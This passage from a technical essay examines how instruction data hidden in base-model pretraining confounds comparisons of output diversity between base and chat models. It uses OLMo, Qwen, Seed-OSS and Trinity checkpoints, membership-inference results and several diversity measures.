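SFT usually trains only the second term. Training on joined text also trains that term, so the resulting base model would already be partly fine-tuned, without any template. They therefore advise caution about using Qwen2.5 to study what reinforcement learning adds to a base model.

The inference is plausible, but the scores alone don't establish it. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) found that the chat template lowered accuracy on 200 mathematics questions for all six models tested. Higher accuracy without the template may therefore be fairly common, and it could have several causes. The scores above also come only from the specialised mathematical models. The general Qwen2.5-7B was included in the answering test, though its developers say they added the mathematical models' data to its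 pretraining.

Qwen's own template also worked reasonably well here, even though it contains turn markers. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 50.6 on MATH500 with it. Qwen3-1.7B-Base, however, produced gibberish with a chat template, so results from one Qwen base model may not carry over to another.

*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning on base models from several families, supports the general diagnosis. It attributes the instruction-following and self-checking of Qwen2.5 base models to extensive synthetic data in pretraining, and warns that these models may not be typical of base models. But it doesn't independently confirm that the developers joined questions to answers, because outsiders can't inspect Qwen's training data.

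In a related test, Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with the R1 template, Qwen's template and no template. Given a suitable set of questions, all three versions reached about 40 per cent. The gain was about 32 points with the R1 template but only 7 without a template. Most of the larger gain came from reversing the drop in score that the R1 template had caused.

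With Qwen's template, the model did best when trained on GSM8K, whose grade-school questions are much easier than the test questions. With the R1 template, it needed a broader set of questions. When a few easy questions produce a large improvement, reinforcement learning has probably brought out an ability the model already had, but that ability could have come from instruction data, mathematical web pages or something else.

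A small gain from reinforcement learning may also mean either that the model has no room left to improve or that it lacks the knowledge to do so. Reinforcement learning barely helped Llama-3.2-3B, for example, but it helped much more after Liu and colleagues continued the model's pretraining, first on mathematical web text and then on questions joined with their answers. This shows that such pretraining can prepare a model for reinforcement learning, but not that Qwen's developers used the same method.

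Phrases such as "wait" or "let's check" are not a reliable sign of reasoning traces either. DeepSeek-V3-Base produced a fair number of them under the R1 template, even though it had the lowest answering rate on bare questions.

### A base model that names another company's assistant

When asked who they are, some base models might answer that they are ChatGPT or another company's assistant. Web text alone could cause this, so the answer isn't enough to conclude that the developer trained on that assistant's outputs. The chatbot conversations that people post online often include the assistant's name and maker. News articles and discussions about ChatGPT also make it the most likely name to follow "I am an AI assistant called".

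Web text of this kind is hard to rule out in the training data of any recent model. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that training on other models' outputs "cannot be excluded" for recent base models such as Llama and Mistral. It treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a relatively clean example of a model before alignment.

If a base model repeatedly claims to be an assistant that people rarely discuss online, that is stronger evidence of deliberate training on the assistant's text than a claim to be a famous one. The model should be compared with base models whose web data ends at about the same date, because the amount of chatbot text online has changed over time. Each question needs many samples, since a single surprising answer could be one the model rarely gives.

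A model may have trained on a lot of synthetic text even if its output never includes an assistant's name. Developers can filter out self-descriptions, as the OLMo 2 team did with some of its SFT data, and most rewritten web pages and mathematics solutions don't include the name of the model that wrote them. This test is probably the weakest of the five, but it can suggest which teacher to look for.

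### Membership inference

Membership inference asks whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Most methods rely on the fact that models tend to predict text they have trained on slightly better than similar new text. A method gives each text a score based on the model's predictions, and texts above a chosen threshold count as members. The area under the curve, or AUC, summarises accuracy over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member:

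$$\mathrm{AUC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{member}}) > s(x_{\text{non-member}})\big)$$

Some texts are easy to predict whether or not the model has seen them. One of the oldest methods, Zlib, corrects for this by comparing the model's loss on a text with the text's size after ordinary file compression. It matched the best of the 18 methods that Shi and colleagues tested on OLMo 2.

Mid-training data was the easiest to detect, but mostly because of the mathematics in it. The table gives the average AUC for the methods that scored at least 0.60 overall.

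| Data | Stage | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered web pages | General pretraining | 0.62 |
| Mathematical web pages | General pretraining | 0.57 |
| GSM8K questions | Mid-training | 0.88 |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics | Mid-training | 0.61 |
| Stack Exchange, programming | Mid-training | 0.61 |
| WildChat conversations | SFT | 0.62 |
| GSM8K with worked solutions | Reinforcement learning | 0.90 |

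Without the purpose-built mathematics sets, the average for mid-training fell from 0.75 to 0.61, compared with 0.57 for general pretraining. GSM8K was also easy to detect in Olmo 3, with an average AUC of 0.97 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.99 for the 32-billion-parameter model. A strong detection result on GSM8K is therefore decent evidence that a model trained on those questions, but little evidence about whether it trained on dialogue or general requests.

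Shi and colleagues left out FLAN, the largest instruction set in OLMo 2's mid-training, because they couldn't match its examples with non-members of similar length. They also tested the chat versions of the models, which had gone through post-training after mid-training, so the results for base checkpoints could be better or worse.

An AUC of 0.61 is too low to judge a single text, but researchers usually want to know about a whole dataset. If the scores of members and non-members follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUC of 0.61 means that their averages differ by about 0.4 standard deviations. With 200 independent texts in each group, the standard error of the difference is

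$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{200}+\tfrac{1}{200}} = 0.1$$

standard deviations, so the difference would be about four standard errors. That is quite convincing, provided that membership is the only difference between the groups.

This condition is hard to meet for a model whose data is secret. Shi and colleagues matched members and non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. When they dropped this matching, the AUC of some methods changed by as much as 0.42. On mathematical web pages, the AUC of one simple method rose by 0.29, while that of Zlib fell by 0.31. A larger sample wouldn't fix this, because it would make a difference in topic or date look as convincing as a difference in membership.

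A positive result also doesn't show when the model saw the text. Copies of public instruction sets are online, so a web crawl may have collected one. A negative result is even weaker evidence, because the methods miss many texts that were in the data, and a developer may have rewritten a dataset before using it.

### Adjusting for unequal exposure

An alternative to testing whether a model has had instruction data is to give all the models the same extra training before comparing them. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) proposed this for benchmark scores in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They define "training on the test task" as using knowledge of a benchmark's tasks when choosing training data. They don't regard this as cheating, since the model need not have seen the test questions. But a model trained on the task will score higher than an otherwise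 equally capable model that wasn't.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues adjust for unequal practice by fine-tuning every model on the same task-relevant data before testing it. Models with little earlier practice gain more from this than models with a lot, so they catch up. On MMLU, newer models seemed more accurate than older ones for the same amount of pretraining computation, but after the adjustment both followed the same trend. High accuracy also appeared in much smaller models, so its apparently sudden emergence at large scale was partly due to unequal practice.

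*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) applies a similar idea using reinforcement learning. Fine-tuned models led their base models by an average of 27 per cent when tested directly. This lead almost disappeared after the adjustment, except in models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, which kept an advantage. Training on a strong teacher's text may add something beyond familiarity with the task.

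To compare output diversity, one could fine-tune a Stage-1 checkpoint and a released base checkpoint on the same small instruction set, then sample both on the same prompts. If an earlier difference in diversity disappeared, a likely explanation would be that one checkpoint had already been trained more on answering requests. But the fine-tuning might also narrow both models' outputs and hide a real difference. It can't recover a model from before alignment, because it gives every model the instruction data instead of removing it from those already trained on it.

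### Calibrating the tests on OLMo

A test result from an unknown checkpoint means little until the same test has been run on checkpoints whose training data is public. The OLMo families are well suited to this. Olmo 3 added instruction data and reasoning traces only after Stage 1, so we know which of its checkpoints were trained on them, although the web pages in the training data may also contain model-written text.

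1. Fix the prompts, sampling settings and scoring rules before looking at the unknown model.
2. Run every test on an OLMo Stage-1 checkpoint and on the released base checkpoint of the same size.
3. Drop or downgrade any test that gives similar results on both. Olmo 3 should fail the template test at both stages, for example, because its chat data had no turn markers.
4. For membership inference, take texts that first appeared in mid-training and compare them with matched non-members. The AUC on the Stage-1 checkpoint should be close to 0.5. A higher value would mean that the two groups of text differ in some other way, or that copies were already in the web data.
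5. Set the thresholds on OLMo 2 and check them on Olmo 3, whose instruction data is quite different.
6. Only then run the tests on the unknown checkpoint, at a similar model size if possible.

For a test that yields a rate, such as the share of requests a model answers before stopping, the unknown model's result $a$ can be placed between the two known ones:

$$z = \frac{a - a_{\text{Stage-1}}}{a_{\text{released}} - a_{\text{Stage-1}}}$$

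Suppose the Stage-1 checkpoint answers 20 per cent of requests, the released base 90 per cent and the unknown model 76 per cent (invented figures). Then $z = 0.8$, and the unknown model behaves more like a checkpoint with instruction data, though it didn't necessarily train on 80 per cent as much of that data as the released base.

Intermediate checkpoints can show how quickly each result changes. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* uses one taken 7,000 steps into OLMo 2 7B's mid-training. If the answering rate jumps early and then stays flat, the test can detect exposure but can't measure how much there was. The falling learning rate could also cause part of any change.

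Both families come from one institute, so a third from another developer would help. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then annealed them on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of "instructive and domain-specific data". They published both datasets, so researchers can count the instruction examples. If a threshold worked on OLMo but misclassified these models, it would be too specific to one developer's data to use on a checkpoint from Qwen or Meta.

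## Choosing a control checkpoint

To measure how late instruction data affects diversity, researchers need a control checkpoint that has trained on less of that data than the released base checkpoint. Several candidates exist, but all of them differ from the released base in other ways, some of which could also affect diversity.

### Splitting the change in diversity

Let $D_0$, $D_1$ and $D_2$ be the output diversity of the Stage-1 checkpoint, the released base checkpoint and the chat model, sampled on the same prompts with the same settings. The total loss of diversity is

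$$D_0 - D_2 = (D_0 - D_1) + (D_1 - D_2)$$

The usual study measures only $D_1 - D_2$. The other part, $D_0 - D_1$, covers everything between the end of Stage 1 and release, which for Olmo 3 means both mid-training and long-context training. In the examples below, "the mid-training part" refers to all of $D_0 - D_1$.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports a $D_1$ of 0.32 and a $D_2$ of 0.11 for Olmo 3 7B, measured as the average distance in meaning between answers to the same prompt. The paper did not test a Stage-1 checkpoint, so the $D_0$ values in this table are invented.

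| Invented $D_0$ | $D_0 - D_1$ | $D_1 - D_2$ | Total loss | Mid-training's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 28% |
| 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 | about 5% |
| 0.25 | −0.07 | 0.21 | 0.14 | none, because diversity rose |

The published figures are compatible with all three rows. If $D_0$ were 0.25, the total loss would be 0.14, and the usual comparison would overstate it by half, giving 0.21. Mid-training would account for half of the total loss if $D_0$ were 0.53. The released base comes close to that value only on story writing, its most varied task, where it scores 0.54.

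Small differences need precise measurements, because with $D_0$ at 0.33, rounding to two decimals alone would allow a mid-training share anywhere between zero and 9 per cent. Averaging the per-prompt differences between checkpoints helps. If those differences had a standard deviation of 0.1 (another invented figure), 400 prompts would give a standard error of 0.005, just enough to tell a change of 0.01 from zero.

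A high $D_0$ also doesn't necessarily mean a wide range of ideas, because some of the variety may come from outputs that don't answer the request. Researchers should therefore score diversity twice, once on all outputs and once on those that answer the request. The second score should use only prompts for which every checkpoint produced enough answers.

### Older base models

An older base model, such as OpenAI's davinci-002, has the advantage that its web data contains little text from chat models. But it differs from a recent model in size, architecture, tokenizer and amount of training, and its weaker predictions alone can make its output more varied.

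Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, show why. Suppose a model gives each possible next token $j$ a raw score $z_j$ and turns the scores into probabilities $\pi_j = e^{z_j}/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of all the $e^{z_j}$. If $y$ is the token that actually comes next, then

$$\text{loss} = \log Z - z_y, \qquad \text{entropy} = \log Z - \sum_j \pi_j z_j$$

Now multiply all the scores by a number close to 1. The model could do this by rescaling its last layer, so if training has converged, the change can't lower the average loss any further. Setting the derivative to zero gives

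$$\mathbb{E}[z_y] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j \pi_j z_j\Big]$$

and the average entropy therefore equals the average loss on the training data. Zucchet and Linderman found that this held closely for OLMo 2 models of several sizes and for Pythia, an older family of open models. Larger models had a lower loss and therefore a lower entropy.

An older model that predicts text less well will tend to spread its probability over more tokens than a recent one, even if neither has trained on any instructions. Zucchet and Linderman conclude that pretrained models assign some probability to continuations that don't belong in the data, so part of the extra spread is probably error. A gap in diversity between davinci-002 and a recent base model would therefore be very hard to interpret, even though token entropy is not the same as a difference in meaning between whole answers. An older model is more useful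 for checking whether a particular behavior existed before chat text was common online.

### Stage-1 checkpoints and the learning rate

A Stage-1 checkpoint is a much closer match. It has the same architecture and tokenizer as the released base and has trained on almost all of the same text. OLMo 2 7B trained on 3.9 trillion tokens in Stage 1, and each of its three mid-training runs added only 50 billion. (The developers' total of 4.05 trillion adds all three runs together.)

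A model's abilities can still change a lot in that short stretch. *How2Everything* (2026) tests models on how-to procedures and gives OLMo 2 7B a score of 10.4 at the end of Stage 1, 22.3 after mid-training and 27.4 after post-training. If this gain is split in the same way as the loss of diversity, 70 per cent of it came before post-training. More training alone probably doesn't explain the jump in mid-training, since the score had risen by only 1.6 points over the last 780 billion tokens of Stage 1. The 1-billion-parameter model's score rose from 1.6 to 6.4 in mid-training and then fell slightly. These scores measure ability, so they don't show whether diversity changed too.

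A raw Stage-1 checkpoint is taken before the learning rate has finished falling. For OLMo 2 7B, the rate was still about a fifth of its peak. $D_0 - D_1$ therefore includes the effects of both the remaining decay and the new data.

Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, measured the effect of stopping a learning-rate schedule early. They pretrained small models from scratch on educational web pages, with complete schedules of 20 and 40 billion tokens. They also took checkpoints at the same token counts from a run scheduled for 160 billion, before its learning rate had decayed. They tested all four models on general multiple-choice tasks, fine-tuned them on 100,000 mathematics questions with answers, and sampled each one 16 times on easy problems from the MATH benchmark.

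| Tokens | Schedule | General tasks, before SFT | MATH level 1, solved at least once in 16 | MATH level 2, solved at least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | Complete | 46.4% | 17.9% | 15.1% |
| 20 billion | Unfinished | 46.1% | 11.4% | 12.6% |
| 40 billion | Complete | 49.4% | 18.0% | 14.9% |
| 40 billion | Unfinished | 49.1% | 9.4% | 8.7% |

The unfinished checkpoints were only about 0.3 points behind on the general tasks. The gap was far larger in the sampled answers, where one unfinished checkpoint solved barely half as many level 1 problems as its counterpart. Two checkpoints can therefore score almost the same on benchmarks and still behave quite differently when sampled repeatedly. Qi and colleagues warn against using mid-run checkpoints in place of fully trained models.

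These models had stopped after an eighth or a quarter of their schedule, whereas OLMo 2's Stage-1 checkpoint comes much later, so its gap may be smaller. The finding also conflicts with *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, in which models performed better after SFT if their learning rate had stayed constant. We can't assume the effect always goes in one direction.

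For diversity, the direction is even less certain. Decay usually lowers the loss sharply, and if entropy falls with loss, decay should make a model more certain about each token even on plain web text. A raw Stage-1 checkpoint would then make $D_0$ too high and exaggerate the effect of mid-training data. But a model that has not finished its schedule may also be able to solve a problem in fewer ways, which would reduce the variety among its correct answers.

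Intermediate checkpoints can hint at whether new data or learning rate decay caused a change, because mid-training introduces the new data at full strength from the first step but lowers the learning rate gradually. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) tests how well OLMo 2 7B learns from examples in its prompt. The model ranked the correct form first on 53 per cent of prompts at the end of Stage 1, 64 per cent after 5 billion tokens of one mid-training run, and 69 per cent in the released version. After the 5 billion tokens, the learning rate had fallen by only a tenth, assuming a linear decay over 50 billion tokens. More than two thirds of the gain had already appeared, so the decay is unlikely to explain most of it. The comparison can't separate the effect of the new data from that of 5 billion tokens of further training, a limitation stated in the paper.

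The same method would work for diversity. A drop soon after mid-training starts would suggest that the new data caused it. A later drop would be ambiguous, since the data may take time to have an effect.

### Four runs from one checkpoint

A web-only anneal controls for the decay in the learning rate. It continues training the Stage-1 checkpoint on ordinary web text, with the same decay and number of tokens as the real mid-training. The resulting model's diversity is a fairer $D_0$ than the raw checkpoint's. For OLMo 2 7B, this run would take 50 billion tokens, about 1.3 per cent of Stage 1.

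Three more runs from the same checkpoint would separate the remaining causes. The amounts below are in billions of tokens and follow Olmo 3's mid-training mix.

| Run | Learning rate | Web pages | Other curated data | Instruction data, question-answer pairs and reasoning traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Stays at its Stage-1 level | 99.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Web-only anneal | Falls to zero | 99.9 | 0 | 0 |
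| Curated | Falls to zero | 55.7 | 44.2 | 0 |
| Full | Falls to zero | 27.4 | 44.2 | 28.3 |

If $D_{\text{const}}$, $D_{\text{web}}$, $D_{\text{cur}}$ and $D_{\text{full}}$ are the diversity scores after these runs, and $D_0$ is still the score of the raw checkpoint, then

$$D_0 - D_{\text{full}} = (D_0 - D_{\text{const}}) + (D_{\text{const}} - D_{\text{web}}) + (D_{\text{web}} - D_{\text{cur}}) + (D_{\text{cur}} - D_{\text{full}})$$

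From left to right, the brackets show the effects of further training, learning rate decay, other curated data, and instruction data with reasoning traces. Question-answer pairs count as instruction data here because they also teach the model to answer. The "other curated" column consists of mathematics, code and scientific papers.

The web pages should come from the same source in all four runs. If the web-only anneal used general pretraining text and the full run used pages selected for resembling helpful answers, one of the bracketed terms would include the effect of that selection.

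Parts of this design resemble experiments by Ettinger and colleagues, who ran microanneals and a full comparison with and without instruction data and traces, but they measured benchmark scores. Anyone with access to the two models from the full comparison could get most of the last bracket by sampling them. The main difference is that the full comparison left out the instruction data and traces but kept the question-answer pairs.

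The brackets always add up to the total, but their sizes depend on the order in which the ingredients are added. The last bracket measures the effect of replacing 28.3 billion tokens of web text with instruction data while the learning rate decays, in a mix that already contains curated data. The same instructions might have a different effect at a constant learning rate or without the curated data. The curated data includes mathematics dialogues written by teacher models, so part of the teachers' influence falls in the bracket for other curated data. A fifth run could replace the teacher-written answers with human ones, for example from Stack Exchange, to separate the effect of the format from that of the teacher's prose.

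The comparison should use one final checkpoint from each run. Comparing a single web-only run with OLMo 2's released weights would be a mistake, because those weights average several runs and averaging might also affect diversity. For the OLMo 2 model that Ashoff and Rodu studied, the Allen Institute for AI has published checkpoints from three separate mid-training runs. Sampling text from the last checkpoint of each would give a rough idea of how much diversity varies by chance, and differences smaller than that variation would not be worth interpreting.

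Finally, all four models should go through the same SFT and then be sampled again. If the full run is less diverse than the curated run before SFT but equally diverse afterwards, the late instruction data only brought forward a loss that SFT would have caused anyway. If the gap remains, the late data made a lasting difference. $D_0 - D_1$ shows when the loss happened but can't distinguish these two cases.

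At Olmo 3's scale, the four runs would take 400 billion tokens, about 7 per cent of Stage 1 for the 7-billion-parameter model. With OLMo 2 7B's shorter mid-training, they would take 200 billion, about 5 per cent of that model's Stage 1. Smaller models or shorter anneals would need much less compute, but the results might not apply at these scales.

### The public OLMo checkpoints

The best starting points for these runs are already public. The model card for *Olmo 3 1025 7B*, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), lists checkpoints from all three stages of base training. Their names begin with "stage1", "stage2" or "stage3" and end with the step number. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used 21 of the Stage 1 checkpoints, the last at step 1,413,814. By the naming rule, a user can load that one as `stage1-step1413814`. The corresponding checkpoint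 for OLMo 2 7B is at step 928,646.

The mid-training checkpoints are also public, so researchers can split $D_0 - D_1$ further without training anything. Sampling Olmo 3 7B after Stage 1, after mid-training and after long-context training would show whether the mid-training data repeated in the last stage had any further effect.

Zucchet and Linderman measured the token entropy of OLMo 2 models before and after SFT and found that it fell on both pretraining and fine-tuning data. This comparison covers the step from base model towards chat model, as $D_1 - D_2$ does, but not the step from Stage 1 to the released base model.

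### Seed-OSS, a pair with and without instruction data

In August 2025, ByteDance's Seed team released two versions of a 36-billion-parameter base model, one pretrained with synthetic instruction data and one without. This pair comes close to the last comparison in the four-run design. The team explains in the model card for *Seed-OSS-36B-Base-woSyn* (2025; "woSyn" means "without synthetic") that it wanted to give researchers a choice because the synthetic data "may affect the post-training research".

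The version with instruction data scored higher on nine of the eleven benchmarks in the card. The table shows the five largest differences.

| Benchmark | With synthetic instruction data | Without |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 81.7 | 61.3 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 80.6 | 74.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (difficult general knowledge) | 65.1 | 60.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 31.7 | 35.2 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 5.8 | 7.4 |

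The two models scored within half a point of each other on GSM8K but 20 points apart on MATH. A comparison of their diversity should therefore avoid mathematics problems, where this gap in ability could distort the result. Everyday requests and story prompts would be better.

This pair has a big advantage over a Stage-1 checkpoint because both models are finished base models from the same developer. If they also followed the same schedule, the learning rate can't explain a difference in diversity. But in the model card, ByteDance Seed doesn't give the schedule, the amount of instruction data, when it was added, or what replaced it in the other version. The two models may also have come from separate training runs, in which case chance could account for some of the difference.

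The exclusion may also be narrower than the name suggests, because the team describes it in one place as leaving out synthetic data and elsewhere as leaving out synthetic instruction data. If only synthetic instruction data was left out, the model could still have trained on web pages rewritten by a model or on instructions written by people. It's a good control for synthetic instruction data, but we can't assume that its training data contained no model-written text.

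The family also includes a chat model, so researchers can sample three models on the same prompts. The score of the version without instruction data would replace $D_0$, although this version is an alternative to the released base rather than an earlier stage of it.

### Trinity's checkpoints from before annealing

Arcee AI has released a checkpoint, TrueBase, that it presents as a cleaner kind of base model. In the blog post *Trinity Large*, the company writes that most base releases "have some instruction data baked in" and that TrueBase doesn't. TrueBase comes from the Trinity Large run after 10 trillion tokens. According to its model card, *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, it has had no instruction data and no learning rate decay.

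The learning rates in the card match the peak values that Sirovatka and colleagues give for Trinity Large, which confirms the second claim. By the end of context extension, the rate had fallen to a twentieth of that peak. The unfinished schedule is therefore a bigger problem here than for OLMo 2, whose learning rate had already fallen to about a fifth of its peak by the Stage-1 checkpoint.

The claim about instruction data is harder to accept in full, because Trinity's rewritten web pages included question-answer pairs. These pages seem to have been in the training data from the first phase, so TrueBase had probably trained on some of the pairs. Arcee may count only chat-style examples as instruction data. VentureBeat writes that instruction data typically enters in the second and third phases of pretraining, but this seems to describe common practice rather than Trinity's data.

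TrueBase was also trained on only 10 trillion of the full run's 17 trillion tokens, so 41 per cent of the training text came later. Arcee's blog post gives the length of the first phase as 10 trillion tokens, which would put TrueBase exactly at its end. The 13 to 4 to 3 ratio in the technical report implies about 11 trillion, which would put TrueBase slightly earlier. Either way, a comparison with Arcee AI's finished base checkpoint, *Trinity-Large-Base*, would combine the effects of 7 trillion more tokens, a different mix, learning rate decay and context extension.

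TrueBase's size is another obstacle. Its roughly 398 billion parameters would take up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes each. Arcee AI's *Trinity Mini Base Pre Anneal* is more manageable, with 26 billion parameters. It had trained on 8.8 trillion tokens, the combined length of that model's first two phases, and its learning rate was still at its peak. Only the last phase of 1.2 trillion tokens separates it from the finished version, which trained on 10 trillion. It is therefore closer to its finished version than TrueBase is to its own, although the last phase still introduces the learning rate decay and the new data mix together.

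I would start by sampling the OLMo checkpoints and the Seed-OSS pair, which requires no new training. OLMo's data is well documented, but the learning rate and the data change at the same time between its checkpoints. The Seed-OSS pair are both finished models, but little is disclosed about their data. If diversity fell in both comparisons, late instruction data would be a more plausible cause than if it fell in only one. If it fell in OLMo but not in Seed-OSS, I would run the web-only anneal next.

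## What published base-versus-chat comparisons measure

Published comparisons of base and chat models usually start from the released base checkpoint, so they measure only the diversity lost in post-training. The five considered here, all from 2025 and 2026, agree that chat models give more similar answers. Karouzos and colleagues cite one of them, West and Potts's *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025), as evidence that base models produce more diverse output. The figures in the other four are hard to compare because the researchers used different rules to decide whether two answers differ.

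### Three measures of diversity

Embedding distance measures differences in meaning. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, a list of numbers, and gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and about 0 if the texts are unrelated. For $K$ answers to one prompt, with vectors $e_1,\dots,e_K$ of length 1, the diversity is the average distance over all pairs:

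$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

Suppose a model gives 16 answers, repeating one answer eight times and an unrelated answer eight times. Of the 120 pairs, 64 differ, so $D$ is 0.53.

The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of different answers. It starts from the table of all cosines, divides it by $K$ and computes the table's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which measure how much of the total lies along each independent direction:

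$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

The score is 1 if all the answers are identical and $K$ if they are all unrelated. The example above gives exactly 2. But 16 answers, each at a distance of only 0.11 from every other, would score 1.8, so a score near 2 doesn't necessarily mean there are two distinct ideas. When a Vendi score and an embedding distance are computed from the same vectors, as in the work of Karouzos and colleagues, agreement between them isn't independent confirmation.

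The simplest measure is the number of clusters. A researcher groups the answers that count as the same and counts the groups, so the result depends on the grouping rule. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, compares the pairs of neighbouring characters in two answers. If $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of pairs, the answers join the same cluster when

$$\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|} \ge 0.4$$

This rule groups "it is safe to eat" with "it is not safe to eat" because they share 16 of 19 pairs. It may also separate two answers that express the same idea in different words.

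The choice of clustering rule can greatly change the measured diversity. The chat version of Qwen3-14B averaged 3.58 clusters in ten answers under the character rule, but between 4.68 and 5.44 when Liu used language models to judge whether two answers implied each other. For another chat model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, all ten answers fell into one cluster on 1 per cent of 200 questions under the character rule. On 50 of those questions, the rate under embedding-based clustering was 78 per cent with one embedding model and 92 per cent with another.

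The affected questions also differed between the two embedding models, whose cluster counts had a correlation of only 0.03. Liu treats the models' similar overall rates as an independent replication. That conclusion seems too strong, because two good measures of the same property should give roughly similar results on individual questions. Cluster counts are more reliable for comparing models under the same clustering rule than for estimating how many ideas a model has.

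### Where Olmo 3 loses its diversity

Karouzos and colleagues followed Olmo 3 7B through post-training, testing 13 checkpoints on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. They sampled 16 answers per prompt. The average embedding distance was 0.32 for the base model, 0.12 for the Think model and 0.11 for the Instruct model, and the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. For the Think model, they measured only the final answers, without the reasoning.

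The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's embedding distance. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common form of preference training. The RL-Zero models are trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base, without SFT or DPO.

| Model | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
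| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

SFT for Think used about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the sharp drop to this narrow choice of teachers. The base had probably already trained on some QwQ traces during mid-training, yet its answers were still more than two and a half times as far apart as Think's. This much exposure evidently didn't cause the collapse by itself, though it could have narrowed the base's answers somewhat.

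Instruct's 38 per cent loss of diversity after SFT is the net result of a larger loss and a partial recovery. Instruct started from the Think model after SFT, which had kept only 38 per cent of the base's diversity, and further SFT on data from more sources raised this to 62 per cent. Training can therefore restore some diversity, so a loss during mid-training need not be permanent.

RL-Zero's figure is high partly because those models changed little from the base model. On GSM8K they solved between 50 and 61 per cent of problems on the first attempt, compared with 56 per cent for the base model and 93 per cent for Think. A judge model preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time.

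### Other models lose it at different stages

*Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) compares story writing in five pairs of base and chat models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 7B and OLMo 2 7B. In every pair, the chat model's stories were less diverse. For the two OLMo families, the study also tested checkpoints between post-training stages. SFT and DPO both reduced diversity, DPO more so, and reinforcement learning changed it little. The paper shows the sizes of these drops in charts.

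Liu also blames DPO, based on results from two other series of models. The numbers below are the average number of clusters among ten answers to each of 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Series | Base | After SFT | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B to Zephyr | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B to Tülu 3 | 9.46 | 9.02 | 9.31 |

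These averages don't support singling out DPO. In the Zephyr series, SFT lowered the average by 0.65 clusters and DPO by 0.62. Liu's conclusion rests mainly on the share of questions with only one cluster, which rose from 0 to 1.5 per cent at SFT and then to 4 per cent. In the Tülu 3 series, the count went back up after SFT, and the final model was not significantly less diverse than its base.

Olmo 3 Base saw an expanded version of the Tülu 3 SFT data in mid-training, where it made up 1.1 per cent of the mix. In Llama 3.1 8B, a full SFT stage on Tülu 3 data lowered the cluster count by only 0.44. If the data acts similarly in mid-training, its effect on Olmo 3 should be modest. The character rule is crude, though, and could have missed a loss of distinct ideas.

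### A base model labelled "pre-trained only"

Liu's main comparison is between the base and chat versions of Qwen3-14B. On the same 200 questions, the base model averaged 9.26 clusters in ten answers and the chat model averaged 3.58. The base model's ten answers all fell into one cluster on 1 per cent of questions, compared with 28.5 per cent for the chat model. Liu describes the base as "pre-trained only" and concludes that alignment caused the difference.

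The label correctly indicates that the model had no post-training, but readers could wrongly take it to mean that the model had seen no instructions. The Qwen3 team's report lists question-answering and instructions among the synthetic text the team generated for pretraining. The 9.26 clusters therefore come from a model that had probably trained on a good deal of assistant-like text, and they can't show how a model trained only on human writing would answer.

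The same fact also counts against the strongest form of the worry about late data, which is that training on instructions before release is enough to make a model repeat itself. Qwen3-14B-Base had such training, yet nearly every answer it gave formed its own cluster. The instruction data may have had some effect on this base, but most of the difference between the two models appeared later.

The count cannot exceed ten, so base models that score near the maximum are hard to tell apart. The three that Liu tested scored 9.26, 9.28 and 9.46, although only Qwen3's developers are known to have put instructions in pretraining. The instructions may have made no difference, or the scores may be too close to the maximum to show one.

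The size of the gap also depends on the limit on answer length. When Liu varied the limit for 50 questions, the chat model's average rose from 3.02 clusters at 40 tokens to 7.46 at 100 and 8.30 at 200. Longer answers leave more room for different wording, so the rise may not reflect new ideas. But at 200 tokens the chat model came close to the base model's 9.26, so the base-to-chat ratio of 2.6 should be quoted only for short answers.

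### Bad answers count as different answers

Every measure above can count failed outputs as variety. Suppose four of a base model's ten outputs answer the prompt, expressing two ideas between them, and the other six go off topic in six different ways. The cluster count is eight. A chat model whose ten outputs all answer the prompt, expressing three ideas between them, scores three, although it offers the user more choice.

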